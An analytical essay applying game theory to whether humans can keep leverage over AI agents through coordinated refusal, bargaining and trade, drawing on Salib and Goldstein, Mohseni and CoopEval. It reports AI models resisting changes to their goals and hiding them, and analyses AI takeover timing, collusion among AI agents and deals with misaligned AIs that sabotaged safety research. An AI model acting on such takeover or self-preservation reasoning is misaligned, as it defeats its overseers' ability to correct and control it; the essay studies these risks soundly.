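Governments have been less receptive than company heads. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A government that cares mainly about winning would gain by speeding up while its rivals slowed down, so better assurance that they were slowing down would not persuade it to stop.

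Amodei's position is also conditional. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China. China would be joining a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead. Both countries might be willing to slow down on some terms yet fail to find terms they both accept.

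Words also deserve less trust in a race than in Cason and Mui's experiments. In the experiments, a self-interested favoured responder had nothing to gain from a false promise, because the payment arrived only if the ruler's scheme succeeded. In the ten-group example, a group that intends to deal gets more if the others refuse, so it has a motive to encourage them to refuse. An AI company that planned to race would likewise benefit from persuading its rivals to slow down.

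Defenders of coordination can reply that the parties can do more than make promises. Verification would make false promises easier to detect, and repeated dealings would let the parties punish them. This reply is weaker when the parties differ greatly in size. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, a theoretical paper on trade, finds that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but that the conditions for this are stricter when the traders are unequal. If the inequality is large enough, only a formal institution that punishes cheating can sustain cooperation. Amodei's follow-up proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Treaties and contracts could also impose penalties.

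A joint refusal can also survive a few committed defectors, since eight of the ten groups can still win something without the other two. But the eight would have to resist smaller bribes, because each gains by leaving if the AI side offers more than 2.50, half of what it would take to break a refusal by all ten.

### How to tell which game it is

That companies are still racing does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a party that expects others to defect will defect in both. Signatures on a call for coordination don't show this either, because even in the ten-group prisoner's dilemma, every group would vote for a rule that bound all ten, since each would then get 5 instead of 1.

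An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma differ in what a party does once it is confident that enough others are refusing. Suppose that evaluators confirmed that every other leading company had slowed down, and that the remaining company could speed up without a penalty. If it slowed down too and stayed slow, it would be behaving as the assurance game predicts. If it pulled ahead, its incentives would be those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each company and country has to be tested separately, since some may be waiting for assurance while others want to win.

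Embedded evaluators provide a partial test of this view. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said after Amodei's essay that his company would adopt them too, according to Outlook India. One would expect companies in an assurance game to match a rival's commitment in this way. But accepting inspection is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than falling behind in a race.

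## The view that a few refusals can be enough

A few refusals could be enough for either of two independent reasons. The AI side may need several inputs at once, so that losing one stops its work however many people supply the others. It may also be divided, so that rival AIs would have to outbid one another for human help. The first reason applies whether agents serve an owner or have their own goals, while the second mainly concerns agents with their own goals.

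### When one missing input stops the work

Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, needs staff, computing power and a lease. Many people could replace any one of its shop workers, but no number of shop workers could replace the computing power. Economists call inputs substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Two suppliers of the same input are usually substitutes, and two different inputs are often complements.

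In the ten-group example, any three groups can supply everything the AI side needs. The next table shows the two extremes. On the left, any one group can supply everything. On the right, the AI side needs all ten groups, because each holds a different input. As before, the refusers bargain together and win half of what the AI side would lose, and the other groups deal without asking for anything.

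| Groups that refuse | AI side's loss if any one group will do | Each refuser wins | AI side's loss if it needs all ten | Each refuser wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the AI side needs only one of the ten groups, no matter which, a single defection is enough to make the refusal fail. If it needs all ten, defections don't hurt the groups that still refuse, and even a group that refuses alone wins 50.

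The table assumes that refusers keep what they win, so it doesn't cover terms that benefit everyone, as a safety rule would. Hirshleifer (1983) studied such shared benefits in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had usually assumed that a shared benefit depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule it depends on the smallest contribution, and under his best-shot rule it depends on the largest. He showed that people contribute too little in all three cases, but that the shortfall tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

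Refusing is a best-shot problem when the AI side needs every input, because one successful refusal is enough. If any supplier will do, it is a weakest-link problem, because the refusal fails as soon as one group makes a deal. This is a problem for the view that a few refusals can be enough, since groups are most tempted to leave refusing to others when only one refusal is needed.

Suppose a safety rule is worth 5 to each of ten groups and a group loses 3 by refusing. If all ten must refuse to secure the rule, a group that expects the other nine to refuse gains 2 by joining them and nothing by staying out. If one refusal is enough, each group would rather another group did it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the groups cannot agree on who should act, there is an equilibrium in which each refuses with a probability of only 0.055. There is then a 57 per cent chance that nobody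 refuses, even though a single refusal would have brought the groups benefits worth 50 for a loss of 3. With two groups, that chance is 36 per cent, and a group on its own always refuses.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

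An agreement about who will refuse would solve the problem. If the ten groups chose one group to refuse and shared its costs equally, each would pay 0.3 for a benefit worth 5. They would still need to coordinate, but only over a small payment.

### Whether to bargain together or separately

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models two groups of workers who face the same firm. In the model, the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements.

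In a simplified example, production is worth 100 and the firm settles with one group at a time. Each negotiation splits the remaining gain equally, and the firm must pay any wage it has promised even if later talks fail.

If either group can do all the work, the firm can still keep 50 by turning to the second group if talks with the first fail. That leaves only 50 for the firm and the first group to split, so the first group gets 25. Once they agree, the firm no longer needs the second group, which gets nothing. A joint union would have won 50.

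If the firm needs both groups, the second can still stop production after the first has settled, so the second group wins half of the 100. The firm expects to keep only the other 50, which it splits with the first group. The first group therefore wins 25 and the second 50, for a total of 75. If they formed a joint union, they would have one veto instead of two and would win 50 between them.

The order of settlement also matters. Aghadadashli and Wey (2015) find in *Multiunion Bargaining* that when two unions are perfect substitutes, the first to settle shuts the other out, but when they are perfect complements, the second to settle gets more. Suppliers who can replace one another therefore have a reason to settle quickly with the AI side, while holders of different essential inputs have a reason to wait.

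When the same calculation is extended to ten groups, those that bargain separately win about 0.1 in total if any one of them is enough for the AI side, and about 99.9 if it needs all ten. A joint negotiator would win 50 in both cases. Groups that hold essential inputs therefore don't need to unite, and can win less if they do.

Separate vetoes can also prevent the deal. Where the groups win 99.9, the AI side keeps only 0.1, so it would not begin a project that required it to put in 1 upfront, and the ten groups would win nothing. The groups would also fight over the order in which they settle, since the last to settle wins 50 and the first wins 0.1.

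Segal (2003) gives a more general condition in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*. Two bargainers gain by merging if the presence of the other parties makes them less complementary, and lose if it makes them more complementary. For example, suppose two groups of workers produce nothing without the firm. If either group can do all the work once the firm is there, the firm's presence makes them substitutes, so they gain by merging. If the work takes both groups, the firm's presence makes them complements, so they lose by merging.

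Differences in bargaining strength can reverse the advice on whether to negotiate separately or jointly. *The influence of heterogenous bargaining strengths on optimal wage negotiations* (Goeddeke, 2010) shows that substitutable workers may do better in separate unions and complementary workers in a joint one. In the ten-group example, suppose each holder of an essential input is so weak alone that it gets only 5 per cent of the gain at stake in its own negotiation. The ten would then win a total of about 40 separately, less than the 50 that a joint negotiator as strong as the AI side could win. A small country with an essential mineral might be in this position.

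### Bribing or coercing a sole holder

One objection is that a sole holder of leverage is also the easiest party to bribe or coerce, because the AI side has to win over only that party, which may not care much about everyone else.

The safety rule in the earlier example is worth 5 to each of ten groups. Suppose that complying with it would cost the AI side 20, and that one group can insist on it because it holds an essential input. The AI side could offer that group 10 to drop the rule. The group would gain 5 by accepting, the AI side would save 10, and the other nine groups would lose 45 between them. Those nine could pay the group to keep insisting, but each would prefer that the others paid. A group that accepts the offer has used its leverage successfully, but only for itself, so having leverage doesn't guarantee that a group will side with the rest of humanity.

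A single target is easier to coerce, but the AI side may have to coerce several. If each holder independently has a 90 per cent chance of withstanding pressure, a refusal that needs all ten groups holds about 35 per cent of the time, and a refusal by a sole holder holds 90 per cent of the time. If three essential inputs each have a different sole holder, at least one holder resists 99.9 per cent of the time. Even if each holder has only a 50 per cent chance of resisting, at least one of the three does so 88 per cent of the time, while a refusal that needs all ten groups almost never holds.

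These figures favour several separate chokepoints over one. But they depend on the holders deciding independently, and a government with authority over all three companies could make them give in together. The figures also count any refusal as a success, including one by a holder who wants only money.

### When AIs are rivals

AIs, or groups of AIs, may have conflicting goals. Some writers on AI risk argue that such rivals would act before they were strong enough to be sure of winning, and would look for human allies, much as Cortés did. An AI that waits becomes more capable, but another AI may meanwhile take the data centres it wants.

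Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of seizing control today and would have an 80 per cent chance in a year. If it cares only about succeeding, it does better to act today when the chance that a rival succeeds first is above 50 per cent. If human allies raised its chance today to 60 per cent, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent. People who refuse to help could therefore delay an attempt, and an AI that acted early anyway would be weaker and easier to defeat.

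The argument gives a reason to expect AIs to bid for human help. It gives less reason to think a few refusals would be enough, because an AI that needs some human allies can usually choose among many. Rivalry between AIs could also set groups of humans against one another, each backing a different AI.

Mohseni calculates how far bidding could raise the human share of resources. Two or more AIs compete for humanity as a partner, and humans can work with only one of them. Recall that θ is the fraction of its full output that an AI can produce without humans. If humans get a share x, the winning AI produces 1 − x of what it could make with all resources and full human cooperation, and a losing AI produces θ. Each AI raises its bid as long as winning is better than losing, so the bidding stops when

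1 − x = θ, or x = 1 − θ

At that point humans get the full value of what they add, and the winning AI is no better off than the loser. As before, this assumes that humans can live on their share.

When an AI's independence is 0.6, a single AI that splits the gain equally with humans, who have nothing without a deal, gives them a share of 0.20. Competition among AIs can raise that share to 0.40. If humans need 0.25 to be as well off as before AI, they get enough only with competition. At an independence of 0.8, competition doubles the human share from 0.10 to 0.20, which is still too little. At full independence, humans get nothing from exchange however many AIs there are, because no AI would gain anything from a deal with them.

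Mohseni's bidding result treats humans as one partner. When both sides are divided, the outcome depends on which side is scarce. Suppose each AI needs one human group and each group can serve one AI. With two AIs and ten equally useful groups, eight groups would have no partner, and they would bid the price down to almost nothing. With eleven AIs and ten groups, one AI would have no partner, and the AIs would bid the price up towards the full value of human help. So a handful of AI developers could compete with each other and still pay very little to the many people who could work for any of them.

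### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Some AI safety researchers want to exploit divisions among AIs by making deals with early misaligned AIs. These AIs have goals their developers did not intend but cannot yet take control. Such an AI cannot count on later AIs to share its goals, so it may stand to lose as much as humans do from their takeover. A developer could offer it money, computing power or a share of future resources. In return, the AI might reveal that copies of itself had sabotaged safety research, do honest work that would make later AIs safer, or not attempt a takeover.

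One company could make such a deal without the rest of humanity. The AI would be the one defecting from any common front the AIs might have formed.

Several obstacles make it hard for a company to strike a deal with an AI. The company has no authority to promise what belongs to governments or to future generations, and a government may object to private talks with a dangerous AI. If capabilities rise quickly, an AI may soon go from being too weak to be worth bargaining with to being too strong to accept any offer the company can make.

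The AI also has reason to distrust the developer, which can train false beliefs into it or show it forged evidence of payment. Without legal rights to property, the AI could not easily stop the developer from taking the money back. The developer may need months or years to find out whether the AI's safety research was honest, and cannot verify a promise never to attempt a takeover. Some AIs behave as though they have different goals in different conversations, so the developer may learn little about other copies from one copy's promise.

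Doubts on both sides can prevent a deal that either doubt alone would allow. Suppose genuine evidence of misalignment is worth 100 to a developer, and the AI would supply it for a guaranteed payment of 20. If the AI thinks it has only an even chance of being paid, it will ask for 40. If the developer thinks the evidence has a 30 per cent chance of being genuine, it will pay at most 30, which is less than the AI will accept.

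The most practical deals are therefore those in which the AI gives evidence that the developer can check at once and receives a payment that it can use at once. These deals could give useful warning that a model is misaligned. They would do less to keep AIs divided, since the AI would have made no promise about its future conduct.

### Whether AI agents cooperate with one another

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how easily AI agents form a common front. The researchers had language models play four social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points.

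The six models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. When they played once with nothing added to encourage cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average in *CoopEval*.

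| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past and of that partner's own partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what players do | 80% |

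Each model proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. One good proposal was often enough to get all of them to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switched to the models that scored best. Cooperation then rose to between 90 and 100 per cent under repeated play, mediation and contracts.

These agents stayed divided only as long as they had no binding contracts. The experimental software enforced their contracts automatically, but agents in the wider economy would need courts, payment systems or their own programs to do that. If they depended on human courts, enforcement would be an essential input, and people could keep the agents divided by refusing to enforce agreements among AIs. Automatic payments on a blockchain might let agents do without courts, at least for simple contracts.

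*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld help from other agents even when they lost nothing by giving it. Its analysis of 8,807 private thoughts, which the agents wrote before acting, attributes many of these failures to deliberate choices, such as holding something back to bargain with. GPT-4.1-mini seldom reasoned this way and did badly through incompetence instead. A model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about behaviour.

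Both sets of tests used artificial tasks, and the models in *CoopEval* date from 2025 or earlier. Agents that play selfishly when instructed to might still unite if they shared an interest against humans.

Copies of one model might find it especially easy to act together, because they would tend to reason alike and might have the same goals. Each could therefore predict the others better than one government can predict another. Mohseni notes that copies of a model, or AIs run by a single developer, may bargain as one party. If so, a million agents from three developers might amount to only three rivals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted together. However, *CoopEval* included games between players powered by the same model, and the recent models still defected in the single-round games, so being copies is not enough by itself. Copies that knew they were facing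 copies, or could talk first, might cooperate more.

### How many refusals it takes

The number of refusals needed depends on the input that is hardest for the AI side to replace. If n equally large holders supply an input and the AI side needs k of them, it begins to lose output when

n − k + 1

of them refuse. In the original ten-group example, where the AI side needs three groups, the answer is eight. It is ten if any one group will do and one if the AI side needs them all. For an AI side that needs several inputs, the lowest answer for any of them is the number that counts.

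To find that number, researchers would have to count the holders of each input and measure how far AI output fell when some of them stopped supplying it. Strikes, power cuts and export controls provide natural tests. The length of the interruption also matters, because a two-year stock of chips would protect the AI side from a one-year refusal. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans. That would show how much leverage people have in total, but researchers would also need to count the holders to find out how few could exercise it.

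The argument from rivalry depends on how many AI parties make decisions separately and want the same human input. If those parties stopped bidding against one another, or could enforce agreements without human help, humans would face a single buyer.

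## The view that humans should trade with AI agents instead of refusing

In the ten-group example, a group that makes its own deal with the AI side (AI agents with their own goals, whose owners count as humans) weakens the bargaining power of the groups that refuse. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that such deals could keep the peace, because both sides would gain more from a long series of ordinary trades than from a war.

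### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner gains by shutting down or retraining an AI that uses computing power for its own goals, much as software companies replace faulty programs. The police and courts would back the owner. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this and have a reason to prevent it. It would also want the resources that people use.

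Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can attack the other, which means trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it, which means leaving it to pursue its goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI therefore counts as an attack. Each entry in the table gives the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
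| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Like the ten-group example with a payment of 6, this is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the order of the payoffs and not on their exact size. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

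The threat of punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted could help a little. Suppose owners could still make AIs work for them but had to treat them less harshly, so that obedient AIs got a payoff of 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 from fighting, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it reduces their payoff.

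### Many small trades

A trade can benefit both parties, but each may be tempted to cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do nothing and 3 if they exchange goods for money. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and does not pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so the seller will not deliver. If a court makes the buyer pay damages and legal costs, cheating yields 2, so both parties prefer to keep the bargain.

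Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if an AI broke it by disempowering humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce many trades, such as an AI's vaccine design for some computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, which companies already have. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, does not have these rights, so its owner can keep everything the shop earns. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to privacy, or rights to copy or improve themselves, because these could make AIs more dangerous.

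If each side gains 3 from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from an attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that this makes the interaction an assurance game, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable.

How much assurance each side needs depends on the value of trade. Suppose trade is worth X in total to each side, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability p. It expects pX from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking, so trading is better if

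p > 1,000 / (X − 4,000)

When X is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when X is 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, and to about 17 per cent when X is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war, which would make the condition easy to meet. They also suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could exploit weak AIs, so choosing to trade instead would be good evidence that they intended to keep trading.

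Salib and Goldstein support their argument with research on people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But peace also makes trade easier, so correlations between the two may exaggerate trade's effect. None of this research shows what happens when one side is becoming able to do without the other.

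### How long trade could keep the peace

In the total of 5,001, a trade in the distant future has the same weight as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient. If a payoff one round away is worth a fraction d of the same payoff today, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side that valued next year's payoffs at less than about 80 per cent of this year's would attack, however long trade could continue. Larger or more frequent trades would make this condition easier to meet.

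The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, even if it attacks after a thousand profitable trades. If the attacker could keep its earlier profits, only future trades would deter it. An AI that expected to need people for only another thousand trades, worth 3,000, would then do better to attack immediately. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. As Mohseni describes the underlying problem, a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other party may prefer to act while it can.

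The peace therefore depends on how long people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could be a long time, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in fees. An accountant would take a full hour and charge $300, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use its chip time for work it valued more.

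Trade works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let people starve. They do not think this must happen as AI becomes more capable, since a very capable AI might develop fusion power and be short of chips again.

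Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position, because wars are destructive and the AI might lose. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect to get 40 per cent of the resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

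By the same calculation, the human share shrinks as AI grows stronger. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning would expect 72 per cent from a war, so it would leave humans at most 28 per cent in a peaceful division. If it were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it would leave them at most 1 per cent. Peace is still possible in both cases, but because people gain less from it, Mohseni compares peaceful agreements with life before AI rather than with war.

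Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by letting them earn money and spend it on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Courts could fine AIs that broke these rules or exclude them from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

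These safeguards are forms of leverage. When courts exclude an AI from business, they organise a joint refusal to deal with it. The refusal would fail if the AI could take its business to a country that did not enforce the exclusion, so the trade view still requires some coordination among humans.

### If people have nothing left to sell

Some writers hope for peace even after AI no longer needs human work. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs without legal rights have a reason to hide their goals from whoever controls them, whereas AIs with rights could negotiate openly. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. One possible reason is that an AI that depends on people for electricity may fear being cut off and want to disempower them first, while an AI with its own supply has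 no such fear.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, however, fear is only part of an AI's motive for attacking. An AI certain that humans would never attack would still get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by ignoring them, because it wants their resources. Barnett's argument is stronger if people own little that the AI wants. An AI with 99 of the world's 100 units of resources could gain at most 1 by seizing the rest, so it would not start a war in which it would lose 2 units. But it might harm people without a war, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

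Barnett may also be less troubled by such an outcome than other writers on AI risk. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions the common assumption that the main goal should be to prevent human disempowerment.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that, in the long run, a law acceptable to all parties matters more than agreement on values. He compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer and live on what they own, so they look for a country that will respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. Robots that took human property might then weaken the rules that protected their own.

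Hanson's argument could hold even if human work lost its value, but only if AIs need property law to deal with one another. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of the first human-level AI might act as a single decision-maker, which would have little use for such a law. AIs might also respect one another's property but not humans' property. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The seizures damaged trade well beyond the victims, as Hanson's argument would predict, but this did not save the victims.

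### Whether a separate deal is defection

Defection means dealing with the AI side for private gain while others refuse, so a firm that sells electricity to an AI is not defecting if nobody is refusing. Salib and Goldstein argue that the firm even benefits other people, because its deal gives the AI more to lose in a war. Refusal can also harm outsiders. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company.

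But their model treats humanity as one player, so it cannot show how one person's deal affects another's. It also assumes that each trade benefits both sides equally. Suppose many people offer the same work and undercut one another, as in Mohseni's bidding example. Each seller gets barely more than the 1 they would get without a deal, and the AI gets almost 5. Trading becomes better than attacking after about 1,000 rounds for the AI, but only after about 5,000 for humans. Competition among people therefore gives the AI more reason to keep the peace and humans less. Someone who mainly fears an attack by AI might accept this, unlike someone who wants people to share in the gains.

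Some deals weaken everyone else more directly. A firm that sells an AI the robots it needs to run its own power stations profits, but it takes leverage away from everyone who could have refused to run those stations. This affects them as a defection would, even if nobody had agreed to refuse.

People can also combine trade and refusal. If competition has pushed their earnings down to barely more than 1 a round, they lose almost nothing by striking together, while the AI loses almost 4 a round. They could go back to work once the AI offered better terms. Salib and Goldstein's game does not include this option. Under their definition, cutting off electricity to shut down AIs would be an attack, but temporarily refusing to repair servers might only be hard bargaining. An AI that could not tell the difference might respond to a strike as if it were an attack.

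### Where the views part and what could test them

Supporters of trade, like pessimists about human division, expect people to deal with AIs separately. The two groups disagree about whether this is mainly a loss, because supporters of trade judge the result by whether it prevents a war, while the pessimists judge it by how much people get. Supporters of coordinated refusal want human groups to reassure one another that they will all hold out, whereas Salib and Goldstein want humans and AIs to reassure each other, which a mass refusal could make harder. Unlike those who think a few refusals can be enough, Salib and Goldstein would hold a chokepoint such as chip production in reserve to deter an attack, and would not use it to demand better terms.

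Experiments could test part of the argument for trade. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. Researchers could offer some of these models a payment they had good reason to trust, and see whether they resisted or concealed their goals less often than models that received no offer. A decrease would support the view, but unchanged resistance from models that took the payment would be stronger evidence against it, because a model might cooperate only until it was strong enough to win.

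Economic data would show whether trade was likely to last. A shortage of chips would favour continued trade more than a shortage of energy would. If AIs kept paying people well for work the AIs could do themselves, comparative advantage would be working as Salib and Goldstein hope. If pay for such work fell towards what people could earn without AI, the peace might hold for a time, but people would have less and less reason to prefer it.

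## What it costs an AI agent to buy off part of humanity

The AI side can pay a group to leave a joint refusal, while the groups that keep refusing lose leverage and receive nothing. Economists call such a deal a contract with externalities because it affects parties who did not sign it. The AI side has to compensate only the groups that leave, so it can often break a refusal for much less than the total loss to all the groups.

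"The AI side" here means AI agents and the people they serve. Sellers would have more reason to doubt that agents with their own goals would pay.

### The price of three departures

In the ten-group example, ten refusers win 50 in total, or 5 each. Nine win 35, eight win 20, and seven or fewer win nothing, so the refusal fails if three groups leave.

If the AI side offers one group slightly more than 5, the group accepts, because it could never win more than 5 by refusing. A second group that knows the first is leaving can win at most 3.89 by refusing, so slightly more than 3.89 is enough. A third group can then win at most 2.50. The AI side can make the three offers one after another, or publish them together and let each group work out what the others will do.

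The AI side pays the three sellers about 11.4 in total and avoids conceding 50, so it gains about 38.6. The seven groups that never sold lose 35. The three sellers also end up worse off, because together they would have won 15 if everyone had refused.

The agent pays even less when all ten groups share the winnings equally, whether or not they refused. A group that leaves still gets its tenth, so it loses only the amount by which that tenth shrinks. Three groups leaving in turn would then ask for 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00, or 5 in total.

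### Why customers sign contracts that harm them

Much of the theory comes from work on monopolies. A monopolist may ask its customers to promise not to buy from rivals, even though a rival would bring prices down. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that customers would agree only if the monopolist fully compensated them for the higher prices. Monopoly pricing costs customers more than it earns the monopolist, so the monopolist could not afford to compensate them.

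Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, replied that the seller doesn't need every customer to sign. If there are 100 customers and a rival must serve at least 15 to cover its costs, the seller can keep the rival out with 86 signatures. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing. A customer who expects the others to refuse does better to refuse too. The customers are in an assurance game, and the seller profits if they expect one another to sign.

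Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that a seller who can offer different customers different terms does not have to rely on this pessimism. The seller can pay some customers enough that they will sign regardless of what the others do, and the rest then have little reason to refuse. The 11.4 in the ten-group example comes from the same reasoning.

Approaching customers one at a time can be cheaper still. In a numerical example from Rasmusen and colleagues, the seller earns 10 from each of 100 customers if it keeps the rival out, each customer loses 14, and the seller needs 90 signatures. Buying all 90 at full price would cost 1,260 to earn 1,000. Suppose, though, that the seller has already bought 70 signatures for 980. That money is spent either way, and the 30 remaining customers are still worth 300, so the seller would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures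 it needs. The next ten customers sign for nothing because they can see that if they refused, the seller would buy the other 20 signatures and keep the rival out anyway. Once customers know that no single refusal can stop the seller, even the first 70 sign for nothing.

The ten groups are open to the same tactic. Suppose the AI side approaches them in turn and in public, and each can accept or refuse only once. If the first seven refuse, the AI side needs all of the last three. Each could get 2.50 by refusing, since the AI side would still buy the other two, leaving eight groups. The AI side therefore pays each of the three 2.50, or 7.50 in total, and saves 50. The seventh group can foresee this and knows that refusing would bring it nothing, so it would accept a token payment. The same is true of every group before it, so the first three groups approached sell for almost nothing.

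This result depends on the AI side making take-it-or-leave-it offers, and on every group looking several steps ahead and expecting the others to do so. Rasmusen and colleagues note that if customers could bargain, one whose signature was crucial might demand the seller's whole profit. In the ten-group example, the third departure saves the AI side 20, so the third group to leave could hold out for nearly that much, but only if the AI side had nobody else to ask. Until late in the sequence, it has other groups to try.

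### Equal offers, secret offers and expectations

The next table shows how the price of breaking the ten-group refusal changes when the AI side makes its offers all at once.

| Offers from the AI side | What each group expects | Cost to the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Different and public | Groups with better offers will sell | 11.4 |
| Secret | Nobody else will sell | 15 |
| Secret | Two others will sell | 7.5 |
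| Equal and open to all ten | Nobody else will sell | 50 |
| Equal and open to all ten | At least three others will sell | Almost 0 |

An equal offer has to exceed 5 per group to win over groups that trust one another. All ten would then accept it, at a total cost of 50, as much as the AI side would save. Director and Levi's objection holds in this case. But equal terms protect only groups that expect the others to refuse. If each group expects at least three others to sell, an offer of 0.10 to every group breaks the refusal at a total cost of 1.

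Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied what happens when a buyer may not offer different terms to different parties, or may not steer them towards the outcome it prefers. Both bans reduce the amount of dealing if each party becomes more eager to deal as others do, but have little or no effect if each becomes less eager. The ten groups become more eager, because a group gains less by refusing each time another group accepts a deal. They would become less eager if the AI side needed all ten, because the last group still refusing could then win 50 by itself. To buy out all ten, the AI side would then have to pay each group 50, or 500 in total, for cooperation worth 100.

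Keeping offers secret removes one of the AI side's advantages. An offer of 3.89 succeeds only with a group that knows another is leaving, and a group that knows nothing about the other offers may still want 5. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-rule offers can occur in equilibrium when everyone sees them, but not when the offers are private and the parties hold "passive" beliefs. A party with passive beliefs does not change its view of what the others have been offered when it receives an unexpected offer. Secrecy does not help groups that already expect the others to sell, because they accept low offers without seeing anyone else's.

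The less a group expects the others to hold out, the less the AI side has to pay it. A group might see a 90 per cent chance that the refusal will fail whatever it does, and a 10 per cent chance that all the others will hold out. It then expects only 0.50 from refusing, so the AI side can buy three such groups for about 1.50. A few early defections can start a cascade by lowering the remaining groups' expectations in this way.

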